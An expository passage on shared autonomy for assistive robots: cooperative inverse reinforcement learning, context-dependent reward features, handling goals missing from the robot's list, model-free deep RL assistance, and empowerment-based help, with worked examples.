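The full cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game is difficult to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduced it to a partially observable decision process. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) then cut the computation by an exponential factor, which made it possible to solve larger problems and relax the assumption that the human is rational. In its solutions, the human acts to teach the robot, and the robot interprets the human's actions as teaching.

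The operator and the controller have to share the convention that exaggerated movements signal a goal. Suppose two cups are ahead of the hand and a bowl is far to the right. An operator who wants the right-hand cup may swing wide to the right to make the choice obvious. A controller that assumes efficient steering will count the swing as evidence for the bowl. A controller that assumes the operator is trying to show it the goal may misread an ordinary wobble as a signal.

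### Goals that depend on context or are not on the list

An operator can want different things in different surroundings even when their priorities stay the same. In *Context Matters* (2025), Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu give the example of a robot arm passing over a stove. The arm's distance from the stove is irrelevant while the stove is off but important once it is hot. A learner that treats these situations as separate tasks has to learn a new reward for each, although the operator's concern for safety has not changed.

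Their method splits the reward into two parts:

$$R(s) = \sum_i \theta_i\, \phi'_i\big(\phi_i(s), s\big)$$

The weights $\theta_i$ express how much the person cares about each feature. The calibrated feature $\phi'_i$ adjusts the basic feature $\phi_i$, such as distance from the stove, to the context. When the stove is off, $\phi'_i$ gives every distance the same value.

To learn a calibrated feature, the system shows the person two situations and asks which one better respects that feature alone. For "distance from the laptop", an empty mug near the laptop is better than a full one. The system then asks which situations the person prefers overall and uses the answers to set the weights. With simulated people and a simulated arm, the method matched the accuracy of earlier multi-task methods with a tenth as many preference queries, and was up to 15% more accurate after five to ten queries.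 In the experiment with a single context-dependent feature, these counts exclude the 100 queries each method had already used to learn its features. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues also found that 12 people could teach the system their own contextual preferences.

An operator would have to answer these questions before starting to steer. The researchers say the framework could also use demonstrations or corrections, which would suit shared autonomy better. In either case, the stove's temperature has to be part of the state.

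A goal missing from the list requires a different remedy, such as adding a "none of these" hypothesis, under which every push is equally likely. Suppose the cups are to the left and right of the hand, the hand moves on a grid in four directions, and the operator pushes forward to reach a spoon. The pushes fit both cups equally badly, so a belief over the cups alone stays at 50:50. With the earlier costs and a prior of 10% for "none of these", six forward pushes raise the probability of that hypothesis to 78%. The controller can then stop helping, as Fu and colleagues' system does when movements fit no goal, but the spoon is still missing from its list.

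### Assistance without a model of the operator

Some methods use neither the list nor the operator model. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, feed the operator's commands into a neural network along with the robot's observations. The network learns by trial and error how valuable each action is given both inputs. Part of its reward is known in advance, such as a penalty for crashing. The rest comes from the operator, who may simply indicate at the end whether the attempt succeeded.

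The robot discards every action whose value falls below a threshold and executes the remaining one closest to the operator's command, even if another action has a higher value. If moving left is worth 10, straight ahead 9 and right 3, and the threshold is 8, the robot goes straight ahead when the operator pushes right. This keeps its response close to the operator's command, and people need that closeness to correct their own steering.

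The method worked with 12 people playing Lunar Lander and in a pilot with four people flying a real quadrotor drone. The operator and the robot together did better than either alone. No one had to specify the landing sites, the dynamics or a model of the pilot's mistakes. But the method needs many attempts and feedback on whether they succeeded. Reddy and colleagues reduce this burden by training first in simulation, which requires simulated pilots. Failed attempts are also much more dangerous with a robot arm near someone's face than in Lunar Lander.

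Schaff and Walter (2020) assume even less about the operator in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*. Their system learns to change each command as little as possible while satisfying constraints that apply whatever the goal is. It significantly improved performance in Lunar Lander and a simulated quadrotor task, with both human and artificial pilots. Like other corrections that ignore the goal, it cannot prepare the hand for a particular grasp.

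More recent evidence tends to favor keeping an explicit belief about the person's goal when the possible goals are known. In a 2026 cursor study by Farhadi and colleagues, their system, which keeps such a belief, outperformed a learned assistant that does not. However, their other tests left it unclear how much the belief contributed.

Another approach is to increase what the operator is able to do, whatever they want. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, build on empowerment, which measures how much a person's actions influence the future. One way to define it is as the mutual information between the person's action $a^H$ and a later state $s^+$:

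$$I(a^H; s^+ \mid s)$$

Suppose an operator is equally likely to push left or right. If each push leads to a different place, the later state shows which one they chose, and the empowerment is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If jugs block both directions and the hand stays put, the empowerment is zero. A robot that clears the jugs has helped without inferring a goal. Du and colleagues compared this kind of assistance with goal inference and highlighted cases where inference fails because the goals are ambiguous or misspecified. These cases show what empowerment can add, but not how often an operator would encounter them.

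*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) gives conditions under which empowerment helps people get what they want. If every reward over states is equally likely and the person cares enough about the distant future, empowerment sets a lower bound on the square of their expected reward, including the usual entropy bonus. The robot doesn't infer a reward, but the guarantee still depends on a uniform prior over rewards. That prior is unrealistic in a kitchen, because it makes the ability to knock a cup off the table as important as the ability to pick it up.
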